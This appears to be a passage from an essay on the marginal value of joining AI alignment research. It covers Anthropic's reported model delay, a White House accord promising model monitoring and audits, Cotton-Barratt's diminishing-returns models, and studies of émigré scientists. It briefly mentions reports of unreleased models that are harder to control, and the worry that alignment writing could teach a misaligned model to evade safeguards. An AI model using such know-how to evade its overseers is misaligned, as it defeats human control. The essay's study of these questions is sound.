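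*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and it released new products throughout the autumn. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence about how investors saw the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

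The delay was small compared with the increase in the pace of development. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace lasted a year and all progress stopped for six weeks of it, the other 46 weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual delay didn't stop all progress, since smaller-scale research continued.

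So elites did act on visible signals, sometimes within weeks and somewhat against their own interests. This supports that step of the hopeful argument fairly well.

### Promises, an accord and a few laws

The claim that safety measures will lead to success is harder to defend. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later it chose to delay a model anyway. The delay is to its credit, but without the pledge, the next decision depends on what its leaders think at the time and how close their rivals are.

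Shah defends such reversals in general. He told Wiblin that firm commitments are a mistake when the research keeps changing. A few years ago, he said, people wanted to include plenty of alignment research in training data so that models could help with the subject. Many now want to remove it, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. A company that had bound itself to the old practice would be doing harm. Changing research is a good reason to revise technical promises, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's case so well, because a competitor's strength has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

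The US government chose voluntary measures too. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

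The accord has gained some substance since. In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February. Existing law may do more than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies and should be able to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its chairman has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

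Binding rules for AI developers are arriving slowly. New York's RAISE Act, one of the first American laws aimed at frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions were at least a year behind the technology. By November he was arguing that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance. He wants it to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own rule requires 14 days, which UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors.

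People inside the companies do not seem to think the problem is under control. Exame relays an Axios report that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable and harder to control. Axios based its report on more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. Employees said some of the models might never be released to the public. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

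### Asteroids, ozone, climate change and the 2008 crisis

Both sides of the 2013 argument used climate change as historical evidence. Muehlhauser listed it with the 2008 financial crisis among the issues that elites had failed to handle wisely, while the hopeful side cited the money spent on it as proof that elites act. Both descriptions are accurate. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992 and have spent heavily since, yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

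The search for large near-Earth asteroids is the easiest success to explain. In 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. Four years later NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it reached that target a little late. The search was cheap, astronomers could estimate how many asteroids remained to be found, and no industry profited from leaving them undiscovered.

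Ozone depletion, which Muehlhauser suggested as a case to investigate, is more like AI because companies profited from the products that caused the harm. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. Manufacturers resisted the conclusion for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. By then manufacturers could see how they might develop substitutes. Fairly few companies made most of the chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join.

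In the 2008 financial crisis, governments acted mainly after the damage had started. Several economists had warned of trouble in the financial system, but Congress approved $700 billion to rescue it only when banks were already failing, less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Elites can evidently move very fast in a crisis, but that helps with alignment only if they are still able to respond. The failures that most worry alignment researchers might leave them unable to.

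In the two successes, elites could measure the danger and afford the remedy. With ozone, they could also stop others from undercutting them. AI shares one of ozone's advantages, since a few companies build the most advanced systems, but it lacks most of the others. Nobody can measure how misaligned a model is the way chemists measure ozone, the product is extremely valuable, and no safe substitute is available. Worse, engineers knew roughly how to replace chlorofluorocarbons when politicians decided to act, whereas alignment researchers are still looking for a method that works. Even an AI treaty as good as the Montreal Protocol would mostly give them more time to find one. We can't estimate a probability of success from four hand-picked cases, but they are a reason to doubt that political will would be enough.

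### When attention adds to the danger

The hopeful argument also assumes that elites who take AI seriously will put their effort into safety, but they might instead decide that they have to build it first. *Elites and AI* quotes the economist James Miller, who imagined two countries that can each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going quickly raises the risk of destroying the world but also the chance of winning a decisive advantage. It lets a country win if its rival goes slowly and avoid defeat if its rival also goes quickly, so each may hurry even though both would be safer if neither did. The incentive to win grows as leaders come to believe AI will be more powerful.

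Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, replied to the comparison with nuclear weapons that someone would have profited from winning a nuclear war, but nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so everyone has an incentive to solve the problem together. Robin Hanson considered Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. Miller's model does depend on each side thinking it might win and survive. Leaders who were sure that haste would be fatal would have no reason to hurry, but few are sure of that.

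The US government's response to the alarm of September 2026 contains both motives. The accord is about controls, but the new task force is meant to coordinate government efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Concern about safety has also led talented people to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that he was working on the risks by 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field. He later helped found Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. Its stock market listing in November raised $81 billion, about eighty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work this year. Some of that will pay for safety research, but investors expect a return on their money.

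Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it leads a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company spread to the others. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks this works but has a serious downside, because Anthropic also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Neither can observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic, so the net effect is uncertain. A growing field with more famous names could still leave less time to solve alignment.

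### Trying and succeeding

It is now reasonable to say that elites at the companies will try to solve alignment, though saying the same of some governments is generous. But a solution is inevitable only if elites will succeed with or without the person who is deciding whether to help. The evidence from 2026 for that is much weaker than the evidence that they will try.

Elite attention can even count against the claim that alignment will be solved without extra help. When a company head makes safety a priority or a government funds alignment research, somebody still has to do the work. A newcomer may be one of the people who do it, and then the elites' success is no evidence that she was unnecessary. Whether another candidate would have done just as well is a question about replacement.

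A good chance of success also does not make one person's work worthless. If Shah's 90% were exactly right, there would still be a 10% chance of extinction to reduce. The work would be worthless only if success were almost certain or if no further work could reduce the remaining risk. Shah and Christiano, two of the field's best-known optimists, did not believe either condition held.

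## How fast does the value of one more researcher fall as the field grows?

One more alignment researcher can make a difference only if the outcome is still open. The size of that difference depends on how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows even roughly. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple model for such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, and writing down a concrete description of human values.

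### A problem of unknown difficulty

In the model, each problem has an effort threshold, D. Effort below D achieves nothing, and effort that reaches D solves the whole problem. Alignment also has a deadline, because a solution may be useless if it arrives after the dangerous systems do. Let R be the total effort, in researcher-years, that everyone else will supply by then. They succeed if D is no larger than R. One extra researcher-year changes the outcome only if D falls between R and R + 1. The chance of that is therefore the probability density of D at R.

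The next step is to choose a distribution for D. Cotton-Barratt has in mind people who are unsure even of the order of magnitude, which he takes to mean that they give no tenfold range more than about a 30% chance of containing D. He approximates their beliefs with a log-uniform distribution between a lowest plausible difficulty, a, and a highest, b. Within those limits, D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. Two formulas follow, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

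chance of success by the deadline = ln(R ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

chance that one more researcher-year is pivotal = 1 ÷ (R × ln(b ÷ a))

The second formula is the slope of the first. Marginal value falls as 1/R because, on a logarithmic scale, going from 5,000 to 5,001 researchers is about ten times as large a step as going from 50,000 to 50,001.

Suppose alignment needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. These limits are invented. They give each tenfold range a 33% chance, which is slightly more than Cotton-Barratt's definition allows.

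| Total effort by the deadline (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Chance that one more researcher-year is pivotal | Average chance per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23% | 1 in 34,500 | 1 in 21,500 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 1 in 69,100 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 57% | 1 in 345,000 | 1 in 88,300 |

Each doubling of total effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. A tenfold increase in effort more than doubles that chance, but it cuts the value of one more researcher-year to a tenth.

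The average value of a researcher falls more slowly than the value of one more, so the ratio between them rises as the field grows. The average is 1.6 times the value of one more researcher at 5,000 researcher-years, and 3.9 times at 50,000. Dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by its headcount therefore overstates the value of a career in AI safety.

The invented limits matter less than they seem to, because the formula uses only the logarithm of their ratio. If the range ran from 100 to 10 million researcher-years, a hundred times as wide, the chance of being pivotal at 10,000 would be 1 in 115,000 instead of 1 in 69,100. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, applies this logarithmic reasoning to problems in general. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved when effort doubles, as in the example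 above. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. If so, differences in how much effort problems receive will often matter more than differences in tractability.

If 5,000 researcher-years have gone by without success, D must be larger than 5,000, and the remaining possibilities become more likely. This raises the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds from 1 in 34,500 to 1 in 26,500, assuming that a solution exists. When a commenter asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked, he replied that the value should be multiplied by the probability that the task is possible. That probability should fall as the failures add up. Someone who started with a 50% chance that alignment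 is solvable should have dropped to 43% after 5,000 failed researcher-years, which cancels more than half of the increase.

### Effort that others have yet to supply

R includes future work. If a constant 600 people work on technical alignment, they will supply 6,000 researcher-years over ten years. If their number instead grows 21% a year, as McAleese estimates it has since 2010, the total will be about 16,400. A newcomer in the first year has the same 600 colleagues either way, but her marginal value in the growing field is little more than a third of what it would be in the static one. So when people confidently expect more attention to the field, the value of joining falls even before that attention arrives.

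Since R is a total, it also changes more slowly than headcount. A field with 5,000 researcher-years behind it and 600 people who will each work for ten more years has an R of 11,000. If the field doubled its staff tomorrow, R would rise to 17,000, and the value of one more researcher would fall by about 35%, not by half.

The expected attention may also fail to arrive. Suppose that R is equally likely to be 10,000 or 50,000. The chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 115,000, the average of the chances in the two cases. Most of that comes from the case in which R is only 10,000. Using the midpoint of R, 30,000, would understate the chance as 1 in 207,000. So the more uncertain the influx is, the less it should discourage someone who would stay through a bust.

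This effect of future growth depends on the deadline. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considered problems that somebody will probably solve sooner or later, so that extra work mainly brings the solution forward. With some simplifying assumptions, he arrived at:

benefit of one more unit of effort = B × p ÷ (current yearly effort × ln(y ÷ z))

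B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the effort so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. For fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times the amount spent so far. On those guesses, each extra dollar would do about $22 of good. He offered this as a first pass, to be redone with better-researched numbers.

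The formula has no separate term for how fast the effort is growing. In a rapidly growing field, one extra unit of effort speeds up a distant solution by less, but the solution is also likely to come sooner, and the two effects roughly cancel. Someone who thinks alignment research will have as long as it needs can therefore give less weight to future entrants than someone who thinks it has to be finished before a particular generation of AI systems.

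Both versions treat other people's effort as fixed. Cotton-Barratt recognised that this could be wrong in either direction, because good early work can attract others, and funders who see fewer opportunities left may move their money elsewhere.

It is also hard to decide whose work belongs in R. Carl Shulman thinks that people focused on catastrophic risks attend to whole categories of activity that the broader world is not trying, and that this work "has its own diminishing returns curve". For him, the test of media attention is whether it leads to more than a few hundred people working on the problem as such. The numbers show what is at stake in the choice. If the whole field will supply 50,000 researcher-years but only 5,000 of them will go to the problem that decides the outcome, a newcomer to that problem has a 1 in 34,500 chance of being pivotal, ten times the chance that the larger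 total implies. (This keeps the same limits on D.)

### From one problem to a whole field

With a single threshold, returns diminish only in expectation. The outcome depends on one lucky or unlucky year, so nobody would observe a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt extended the model to fields with many separate problems, where he expected diminishing returns to appear in the record.

A field might have ten problems that each take one researcher-year, ten that each take ten, and ten that each take a hundred, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest solve ten problems in the first 10 researcher-years, ten more in the next 100, and the last ten in the next 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" loosely, as in Moore's law. It requires difficulties that range over several orders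 of magnitude, benefits that are unrelated to difficulty, and no single discovery worth far more than the rest. If alignment has one central problem whose solution is worth more than everything else together, the single-threshold model fits better.

Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest, so he also tried the opposite assumption, that they split their effort equally across all the problems. He put 100 problems in a spreadsheet, each 5% harder than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubted that the slower decline was realistic, because it happens when researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that are left. In most real fields, the number of open questions grows as people work on them.

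If effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line, which historians of science can check. Cotton-Barratt found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978) from the observation that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. American drug approvals show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt also cites the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, but it fits logarithmic returns only if the effort spent on learning grows with production and separate improvements combine multiplicatively.

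A straight line is evidence for logarithmic returns over some alternatives. If output grew with the square root of effort, for example, it would still rise exponentially, but at a slower rate. However, a count of first-rate discoveries depends on someone's judgement of what is first-rate, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug figures may have causes other than a shortage of easy drugs. He also chose these examples because they fit logarithmic returns, and he asked readers for counterexamples.

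He uses an example from medicine to show how returns can be estimated from a trend. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and people gain six months of healthy life per decade, then each 3% added to the total buys about 18 days of healthy life. Alignment has no equivalent of healthy life expectancy, so its returns are hard to estimate this way.

He also expected the law to fail at the beginning and end of a field. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which he cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number in each field. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. The difference is large:

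| | Marginal value after total effort doubles | After it grows fifteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 50% of its former level | 7% |
| Square-root returns | 71% | 26% |

Alignment is young compared with most sciences, and Christiano's complaint that no proposed fix is yet reliable suggests that the field is not close to finished. Its returns may therefore be falling more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. This is a reason to treat the rule as pessimistic for a young field, but it doesn't give us a number to replace it, because Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of eminent contributors measures progress.

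### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists study the same question with an idea production function, an equation for how quickly researchers produce new ideas. The best-known version comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier growth models had implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones showed that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this. His equation is usually written as:

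new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. Twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas if the exponent λ equals 1, but fewer if λ is lower, because they partly repeat one another's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

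In this equation, λ is also the ratio of marginal to average value. If λ is 0.5, one more researcher adds half as much as the average researcher, and doubling the workforce raises output by only 41%. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure these exponents, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which suggests that λ is well below 1. Sequeira and Neves also found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. Most of these studies measure inputs in dollars or researchers and outputs in things like patents, so they may be a poor guide to a field that produces few patents.

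Cotton-Barratt's R doesn't account for duplication, so a hundred people working for one year count the same as ten people working for ten. With λ at 0.5, and ignoring the stock of ideas, the ten people would produce about three times as much. They can read one another's results before choosing their next project, whereas many of the hundred will start the same obvious project at the same time. A sudden rush into alignment just before a deadline would therefore produce less progress than you would expect from its researcher-years. But duplication doesn't make returns fall faster as the field grows. In a field with a steady workforce, adding duplication to Cotton-Barratt's model multiplies the marginal value by λ at every size, so that value is still proportional to 1/R.

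In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found sharp declines in research productivity in agriculture, medicine and individual firms.

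This is close to what logarithmic returns predict, since exponentially growing effort produced doublings at a steady rate. But how much a researcher's contribution has fallen depends on the unit. A chip researcher today contributes far fewer doublings than one did in 1971, but vastly more transistors. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress. A field that halves its remaining failures every two years with an ever larger staff would look stagnant or successful depending on whether the last few failures are the ones that matter.

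The 18-fold figure also describes average productivity in mature industries over four decades. It is good evidence that growing fields need more and more people to maintain their pace, but an alignment researcher can't use it to work out how far this decline has gone in her field.

### When extra effort does nothing, or does more

The log-uniform distribution represents ignorance, so we should replace it when we know something about the problem. One commenter on the tractability post gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the virus appeared, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could never have paid for distributing doses to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

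Suppose experts know that a safety project needs between 20,000 and 30,000 researcher-years, with every value in between equally likely. If others will supply 5,000, one more researcher-year is worthless. If they will supply 25,000, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being pivotal, about 17 times what the log-uniform model gives. The value of one more person therefore rises from zero as the field grows, then falls back to zero once others will supply more than 30,000. Parts of alignment that consist of known engineering, such as installing monitors on every system a company runs, may work this way, but the search for a method that makes a model trustworthy probably doesn't.

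Extra effort also achieves little when the outcome is nearly settled, even if nobody knows which way. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a city council vote. In one case, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has made up her mind and most councillors will follow her, but the campaigners don't know which side she is on. The campaigners put the odds at 50% in both cases, yet lobbying councillors is much more useful in the first.

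Forethought's model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, α. If the true chance of success is p, effort then raises it by α × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. When p itself is uncertain, the expected gain is:

α × (mean of p × (1 − mean of p) − variance of p)

If the true chance p is known to be 50%, the gain is 0.25α. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, its mean is still 50%, but the gain is about 0.01α, a twenty-fifth as much.

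The same thing happens in Cotton-Barratt's model if we assign a 45% chance to alignment needing so little work that companies will certainly do enough, a 45% chance to its being insoluble or needing more work than anyone could supply, and a 10% chance to D lying between 1,000 and 1,000,000. At 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is about 48%, but the chance that one more researcher-year is pivotal drops to 1 in 690,000. So people who are confident that alignment will be solved, people who are confident that it won't be, and people who can't decide between these views can all agree that one more researcher matters little.

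How polarised a person's beliefs about alignment should be is a matter of judgement. Another commenter on the tractability post cites Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that its staff saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Shah is more optimistic and thinks that nothing makes catastrophic misalignment likely by default. Forethought applied its model mainly to whether humanity, if it survives, achieves a very good future, and estimated that uncertainty cuts the value of work on that question by about 60%. It guessed that the reduction is smaller for work on survival, partly because near misses with nuclear weapons give us some evidence about how secure survival is. That guess depends on α being similar for both, and Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems. Work with a low chance of success can still be worthwhile if extra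 effort raises that chance a lot.

Very small fields can have increasing returns instead, because a group may need a minimum number of people before its work is of much use. An experiment might need one person to train a model, another to design the test and a third to get access to computers, and any two of them might produce nothing without the other. Funders have a similar problem. One person who investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors found no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to donate.

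In Cotton-Barratt's model, the lower limit a on the work needed acts like a critical mass. If others will supply 800 researcher-years and the problem needs at least 1,000, one more adds no chance of success, but 300 more add a 1.4% chance. Even at 2,000, the next researcher-year adds a greater chance of success (1 in 13,800) than the average one so far (1 in 19,900), and the average overtakes it only at about 2,700. Below the critical mass, expecting others to follow makes joining more attractive, the reverse of the effect in a large field. Alignment as a whole, with over a hundred organisations, has presumably passed this stage, but a new line of research with two people in it may not have.

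### When the risk grows along with the field

These formulas give the chance of making alignment succeed, which is worth little if AI would have been safe anyway. The value of the work is therefore that chance multiplied by the risk, defined here as the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone unless researchers find a solution by the deadline.

The events that draw people into a field may also raise estimates of the risk. Suppose a researcher at first puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and expects others to supply 10,000 researcher-years. One more researcher-year then has a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million of preventing the catastrophe. After several serious incidents, she puts the risk at 25%, and total expected effort rises to 50,000 researcher-years. The chance is still about 1 in 1.4 million because the risk and the expected effort have both grown fivefold, so she has no more reason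 to leave the field than before.

This offset is limited because a probability can't exceed 100%. Someone who starts at 5% can raise her estimate at most twentyfold, and someone who starts at 25% only fourfold, but the field's size has no such limit. Published estimates have moved less than that. Christiano gave figures of 10% in 2019 and 22% later. They measure different things, but even if they were comparable, the increase would offset only a little more than a doubling of total effort. Bad news may also be about difficulty as well as danger. Evidence that easy methods fail shifts D upwards, towards the range where extra work in a large field still matters, but evidence that no method can work lowers the value of all alignment work.

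At a risk of 25% and a total of 50,000 researcher-years, ten years of one person's work would have about a 1 in 138,000 chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, equivalent in expectation to saving about 58,000 lives. This estimate depends on the invented limits on D, and it assumes that all researchers are equally good and that nobody else would have done the work.

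## What happened when talent poured into other research fields?

We can't tell from models alone how much a newcomer adds to a crowded field. The influx into alignment is too recent to provide much evidence, but economists have studied earlier influxes into other sciences. The most useful cases are those in which political events led scientists to move abroad, because those scientists didn't time their move to when their field was about to flourish.

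### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities read their letters and decided who could publish abroad, and Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, while the average American mathematician published 7.

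In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran used the difference in specialities as a natural experiment. They measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared how the Americans with the most and least overlap fared after 1992. Both groups lived through the same recessions and budget cuts, so the arrival of the Soviets is the most likely reason for a gap that opened between them.

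An American whose fields matched the Soviets' perfectly (a correlation of 1) published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0). Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But hardly any Americans had that much overlap. Among the ten most prolific, the highest correlation was 0.63. The average thesis adviser's was 0.09, which predicts a loss of a fifth of a paper over 17 years.

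The losses fell mainly on the people closest to the newcomers. Among the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians, the expected number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by about a fifth. Mathematicians whose university had hired an émigré were more likely to move to another university, by about 10 percentage points for those early in their careers. Among Americans with less than ten years' experience, full overlap with the émigrés' research areas roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing.

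Some Americans learned from the arrivals. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, for help. He soon expected them to solve it together. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work, though they may already have been an unusually strong group.

It is harder to tell whether American mathematics as a whole gained. Borjas and Doran first projected each American's earlier publishing record forward to 1999, which gave 9,482 papers a year. The Americans actually published 8,875 and the émigrés 371, a total of 9,245. By this estimate, the Americans' shortfall was larger than the émigrés' output. However, this method counts the effects of anything else that reduced publishing in the 1990s as effects of the émigrés, and federal funding for mathematics fell slightly in real terms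 over the decade.

Their second method, which compares exposed mathematicians with unexposed ones up to 2008, suggests that the influx raised total output by 284 papers a year, with a standard error of 166. The émigrés themselves published 433 a year. The estimate is statistically compatible both with a rise of 433, which would mean they displaced no one else's papers, and with no rise at all, which would mean they merely replaced Americans. Borjas and Doran are right that they have no evidence of a large increase, but their figures also fit a net addition of two-thirds of the émigrés' output.

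Both calculations also leave out everyone who began publishing after 1989. Borjas and Doran examined students separately and found that those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year. But only 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields did worse, so the average student was probably slightly worse off.

If a mathematician leaves for Wall Street because an émigré got the post she wanted, she loses her career in mathematics, but the field gets his theorems instead of hers, and his may be better. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that American mathematics exchanged some proofs for a slightly larger number of slightly more interesting ones. They add that a lost proof, even a dull one, might later have become the foundation of an important one.

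The same distinction applies to alignment. If a newcomer beats another candidate to a post, the rejected candidate is disappointed, but the field loses only if he would have done better work than the newcomer. The effect on the field also depends on what he does next. He might take up a problem that nobody else is studying, or join a team that makes models more capable.

### German Jewish chemists and American patents

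In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their jobs. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States. One of them, Arnold Weissberger, failed to find a university post in Britain and eventually took a job at Kodak in Rochester, New York.

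Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that émigré chemists raised patenting by American inventors by 31% in the fields where the émigrés worked. They compared 60 patent classes in which the émigrés were active with 106 in which other German chemists were, excluding the émigrés' own patents. In the émigrés' classes, American inventors' patents rose from an average of 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards, while in the other classes they rose from 218 to 249. The 31% estimate adjusts for factors such as the age of each technology.

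The émigrés might have joined fields that were already about to grow. Moser and colleagues therefore also estimated the increase using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career, and got 71%. The estimates became less precise, and in one version smaller, when they allowed each patent class to continue on its own earlier trend. Either percentage is a lot to attribute to 26 people, only 13 of whom held American patents. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a broader movement, and identify 34 younger German chemists who also went to the United States.

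Of the 210,410 American inventors who had patented in these classes before 1933, those who worked mainly in the émigrés' fields were, if anything, slightly less likely to patent afterwards. The increase came from people new to the fields. Each of the émigrés' classes attracted about 58 extra new inventors a year, an increase of 35%, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

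Some of these newcomers worked directly with the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. This comparison exaggerates the émigrés' influence, since anyone who shared a patent with an émigré after 1933 was bound to have at least one patent from those years. Still, the collaborators obtained most of the 568 without an émigré.

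### Room to grow

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, established researchers in the newcomers' fields did not benefit. Total output rose in chemistry because new people entered the field, and Borjas and Doran's totals exclude new entrants.

| | Mathematics after 1992 | Chemistry after 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals in the United States | 336 mathematicians | 26 professors and lecturers |
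| Established Americans in the same fields | Lower output | No gain, perhaps a slight loss |
| New American researchers | Outside the totals | 35% more entrants |
| Total output | No clear change | 31% more patents by Americans |
| Scope for growth | Few extra posts or journal pages | No quota on patents, and jobs in industry |

There was probably a real difference as well. American mathematics had almost no room for extra people. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the leading departments it fell. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all refused. Borjas and Doran also found larger losses in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians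 published in international journals, which suggests that the Soviets competed for both jobs and journal space.

Inventors don't have to compete for journal space to get a patent, and a company can hire another chemist whenever it expects to profit from the work. Moser and colleagues mention fixed journal space as a possible reason for the losses in mathematics. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and the two influxes happened sixty years apart and differ in many other ways.

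Alignment has more room to grow than mathematics had, because its funding and the space for papers at the main conferences are expanding fast. But the number of experienced mentors and grantmakers grows slowly. A person who takes one of a mentor's four places is much like an émigré who took a post at Harvard. Someone who founds an organisation with new money is more like the chemists, if she can hire people who weren't already working on alignment.

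If chemistry is a guide, famous newcomers probably won't make researchers already in alignment more productive. The benefit of an institute like Tsimerman's would come slowly, and mostly from the people who follow him into the field. Émigré fields in chemistry had their largest lead over other fields in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the dismissals. On a similar timeline, much of the benefit to alignment would come too late if dangerous systems arrive within ten years.

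Both influxes were much smaller, relative to their fields, than alignment's. The émigrés added about 1% to the number of mathematicians already working in America, and technical AI safety grows by far more than that in a single year. Displacement could therefore be much worse in alignment if the number of jobs stops growing. It could also be milder, since most alignment researchers are recent arrivals and have less invested in one speciality.

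### New ideas in a large field

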